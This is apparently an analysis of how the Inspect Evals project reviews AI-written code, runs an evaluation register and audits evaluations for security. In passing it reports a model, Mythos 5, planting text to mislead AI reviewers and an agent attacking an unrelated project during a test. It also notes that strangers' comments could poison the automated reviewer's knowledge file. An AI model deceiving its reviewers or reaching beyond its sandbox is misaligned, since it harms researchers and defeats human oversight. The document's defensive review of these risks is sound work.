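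Abbas and colleagues recognized that a central collection could become a single point of failure and spread its errors to everyone who used it. They were thinking of biases and mistakes, but a planted error would spread the same way.

The review also took a lot of staff time. In 2025 the maintainers asked UK AISI to fund the equivalent of three full-time staff, up from 1.5, and received funding for 1.2. They had promised a first response to each pull request within three days. One contributor reported that the maintainers met that target for five of his six pull requests and tested his changes themselves. His comment appeared in the project's funding appeal, though, and contributors who agree to support an appeal are probably more satisfied than most.

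### AI agents as authors and first reviewers

Inspect Evals recommends coding agents to its contributors, while projects such as Gentoo ban AI-written code. The maintainers believe that current agents work best in "centaur" mode, with a person and an AI system working together, and their policy in the Inspect Evals contribution guide follows from that:

- A person must review and test all AI-written code before submitting it.
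- An agent may open a pull request only as a draft. Its user marks the request as ready after reading the code.
- An agent may write the first description of the change and answer comments from other AI systems, but people must write the replies to human reviewers.
- The maintainers label their own AI-generated comments.

The maintainers don't mind AI-written code that meets their standards, but they don't want to talk to an AI system without knowing it. Under Inspect Evals' instructions for agents (*AGENTS.md*), an agent whose user insists that it reply to a human reviewer should add a line naming the AI that wrote the comment.

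Like the disclosure rules at other projects, these rules depend on honesty. Users can mark a draft they haven't read as ready with one click, or delete the label from a comment. *AGENTS.md* also generally gives the user's instructions priority over the project's workflows. The rules are most useful with well-meaning contributors, who may not have realized that a maintainer expects them to have read the code.

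Claude Code usually reviews a pull request before any person does, but a person must still approve the change. It compares the changed files with the project's standards, looks for gaps in the tests and posts a list of problems. The maintainers ask it to err toward reporting too much, because they can dismiss a petty objection more easily than they can notice a missing one. It doesn't run the evaluation, so it can't check whether the evaluation works.

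The automated reviewer also reads a file of background knowledge about the repository, which other agents compile from past pull requests, issues and comments, some of them written by strangers. This file can affect what the reviewer treats as normal, so a maintainer should read changes to it as carefully as changes to a scorer. The project has one check aimed directly at security, a program called zizmor that looks for dangerous settings in GitHub workflows, including the kind that exposed Trivy's token.

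Before the maintainers stopped taking new evaluations, Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist* required each one to come with a summary of the code's quality, a report on whether the evaluation measured what it claimed to, and an analysis of transcripts from each model tested. A maintainer then reviewed the code. Contributors could prepare the documents by hand, but the maintainers warned that this was a lot of work and recommended using agents, so AI systems probably wrote much of the evidence that the human reviewer saw.

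### The register of May 2026

On May 8, 2026, the maintainers stopped accepting code for new evaluations. By then the repository held more than 120 evaluations. New evaluations now stay in their authors' repositories, and Inspect Evals lists them in a register.

Inspect Evals' *About the Register* attributes the change to two conflicts. Users wanted reliable evaluations, which only thorough review could come close to guaranteeing, but reviewing every submission thoroughly put off contributors and took too much work. Users also wanted results to stay the same over time, which was hard to provide in a single package. If two evaluations need different versions of a library, pinning both versions makes it impossible to install the evaluations together. If the maintainers pin neither, an update can break an evaluation or change its scores. Some evaluations had stopped working when a Hugging Face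 library moved to version 4.0.0.

Neither reason has to do with security. The maintainers compared their situation to Helm's, a tool for installing applications on Kubernetes. Helm's developers had kept all their installation packages in one repository until it grew too large, then moved to a central index of packages that other people host.

To enter the register, an evaluation's repository must meet four requirements:

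1. It lists Inspect as a dependency.
2. It marks each task with Inspect's standard label, so that Inspect can find it.
3. It includes a pyproject.toml file, which describes a Python package and its dependencies.
4. It pins external assets, such as datasets that the evaluation downloads.

The last requirement matters most for trust, because without it somebody could replace a dataset after the evaluation had entered the register. But the register's user guide, also from Inspect Evals, lists only the other three requirements, and none of the checks in the guide covers this one. Authors may therefore not know about the requirement, and the maintainers may not be enforcing it.

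An author submits a short file that names the repository and one exact commit. Automated checks confirm that the repository is public, that the commit exists and that the evaluation's name isn't already taken. Claude then reads the code to see whether the evaluation matches its description. It also looks for cryptocurrency mining, credential theft, arbitrary system commands, and any setup that would run a model's code directly on the researcher's machine. A finding blocks the submission unless a maintainer overrides it. If the author later wants the register to point to a newer commit, Claude reviews the code again.

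### What a pinned commit guarantees

If an author edits an evaluation's repository the day after registering it, people who follow the register's instructions will still get the pinned commit. But pinning doesn't help them if the code was already bad at registration.

The maintainers write that whoever moves an entry to a new commit has "vouched for the eval at that particular commit." But that person is often the evaluation's author. Besides the author, Claude may be the only reviewer certain to have read the code, because the guide doesn't require the person who merges the entry to do so.

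| | Evaluation in the Inspect Evals package | Evaluation in the register |
|---|---|---|
| Review of a new evaluation | Automated tests, an AI review and a maintainer's review | Automated checks and an AI review, which a maintainer can override |
| What the user installs | One package from PyPI | The author's repository at the pinned commit, plus its dependencies |
| Who normally fixes mistakes | Inspect Evals' maintainers | The author |
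| Who is exposed to bad code | Potentially everyone who installs the package | People who choose that evaluation |

The last row describes an advantage of the register that partly addresses the concern about a single point of failure. Someone who wants to test a model's chemistry knowledge no longer has to install code from whoever wrote an unrelated coding test.

However, pinning a commit doesn't by itself fix the versions of its dependencies. Users copy the repository and install the dependencies themselves, and the register doesn't require a lock file, so two people who install the same commit a week apart may get different versions. The pin would not have protected a user who installed LiteLLM as a dependency on the morning in March when it was compromised. The main package has the same weakness. Only one of the 15 dependencies listed on the page for version 0.30.0, released in November,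 has an exact version. An author can also delete the repository, and then nobody can install the evaluation from it.

Users of registered evaluations also run the author's task and scorer on their own machines, outside the sandbox. Most researchers don't have time to read a whole repository before trying an evaluation, so the project wrote a procedure for an AI agent to read it for them.

### The security audit workflow

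A copy of the procedure appears in SkillsMP's *Security Audit*, a page on a website that collects instructions for AI agents. A user gives the agent the address of an evaluation and asks whether it is safe to run. The agent reads the code without running it and looks at eight subjects. These include code that runs during installation, the sandbox's settings, the sources of downloaded files and the repository's history. Every report must answer three questions:

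- Does the evaluation contain malicious code?
- Does it download files that somebody could replace, or that come from places such as personal websites?
- Could the model under test reach the user's machine?

The evaluation counts as "unsafe" if the answer to any of these questions is yes, or if there is even one severe finding elsewhere. The agent has to point to the exact line behind each finding so that the user can check it.

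The procedure handles hacking evaluations sensibly. An instruction to steal a password is fine if the model can reach only a sealed container, but dangerous if the container has access to the researcher's files. The agent must also report tasks that ask for something that doesn't exist, because a capable model may break out of its container to look for it elsewhere. The faulty instructions in UK AISI's July test may have put Mythos 5 in a similar position.

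The workflow documents some of its own limits. An agent may be unable to read every row of a large dataset, even though some datasets contain text that later runs as code. The workflow tells the agent to list the files it skipped and not to confuse finding nothing with having checked thoroughly. It doesn't assess whether an evaluation measures the right thing, so the agent could correctly call an evaluation safe even if its scorer passes dangerous answers.

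When the user gives a GitHub address, the agent reads the latest version of the code, which may not be the commit in the register. The report records which commit the agent read, so a careful user can compare the two. The agent also rates unpinned dependencies, which exposed so many projects to LiteLLM, as a medium risk. If an evaluation's worst problem is medium, none of the three possible verdicts fits and the agent has to improvise one. "Safe" and "safe with caveats" allow only low risks, and "unsafe" requires a high risk or a yes to one of the three questions.

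The list of common pitfalls also omits text planted to mislead the auditor, a trick that Mythos 5 tried on AI reviewers. The audit is still much better than running a stranger's repository unread, especially if the user checks the cited lines. A "safe" verdict should count for less than an "unsafe" one, because the agent can show the user a dangerous line but can't show that none exists.

### The pre-approval rule

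After the register opened, outsiders were still welcome under the contribution guide to send fixes for the evaluations that remained in the main repository, but they first had to open an issue describing the problem. The page for version 0.22.0, released on September 25, 2026, has a notice that the project had changed its policy "to only accept PRs [pull requests] from pre-approved contributors". The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), the page for the November 23 release, has the same notice.

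The rule therefore began between May 8 and September 25. The notice doesn't include a reason for the rule or the process for approving contributors, and the maintainers don't appear to have published either elsewhere. A shortage of reviewers is at least as likely an explanation as UK AISI's July incident. The maintainers had been short of staff since 2025, and other projects restricted outside pull requests in 2026 for that reason. The July incident happened in the same period, but no published statement connects it to the rule, and the agent involved attacked an unrelated project.

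Anyone else who finds a problem can open an issue and upload Inspect logs that demonstrate it. The maintainers then study the logs to find the cause and judge how serious it is.

This makes good use of what outsiders know. A researcher who notices that a scorer has marked a correct answer wrong can show the maintainers that answer. The maintainers can check the evidence without trusting the researcher, much as a kernel developer can run a reproducer. They then write the fix themselves or leave it to someone they've approved, so a stranger can't hide a second change inside a useful one. It's sensible to be strict about who writes the fix, since even a short change to a scorer can alter later results.

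But a log can also cause Inspect to run a stranger's code. The maintainers had been inviting logs from the public for at least a month before Inspect's October fixes reduced that risk. They would be wise to open them only on a machine that holds no publishing credentials. Evaluators who test unreleased models may be unable to share their logs.

The project also loses some help under the rule. A user who has already found and fixed a bug can no longer simply send the fix, so someone on a small team has to do the work again. Organizations may fix their own copies and never share the fixes, which would bring back some of the duplicated work the collection was meant to end.

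Newcomers lose a way to learn and to become known. The applicant in Manifund's *1 month full time contributing software to inspect* wanted to add evaluations full-time, partly to find out whether the work suited them. Under the old rules, they could send a small fix, get comments from an experienced reviewer and gradually take on more. Now they need approval first, with no public explanation of what earns it. With Vouch, newcomers are at least told to introduce themselves in an issue. Inspect Evals could easily publish a short note on how to apply.

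Like other checks on people, approval wouldn't stop someone using a stolen account or someone as patient as Jia Tan, but it does mean the maintainers review changes from fewer people.

The register remains open to strangers. The November release page still invites people to list their evaluations. The register's guide asks for a pull request, but *About the Register* also lets authors apply by opening an issue. Someone without approval can therefore offer users an entire new evaluation, including its scorer, even though they can't correct a typo in an old scorer. Listing an evaluation may now be the easiest way for a newcomer to start building a record with the project, and it is also the one way that doesn't require a maintainer to read their code.
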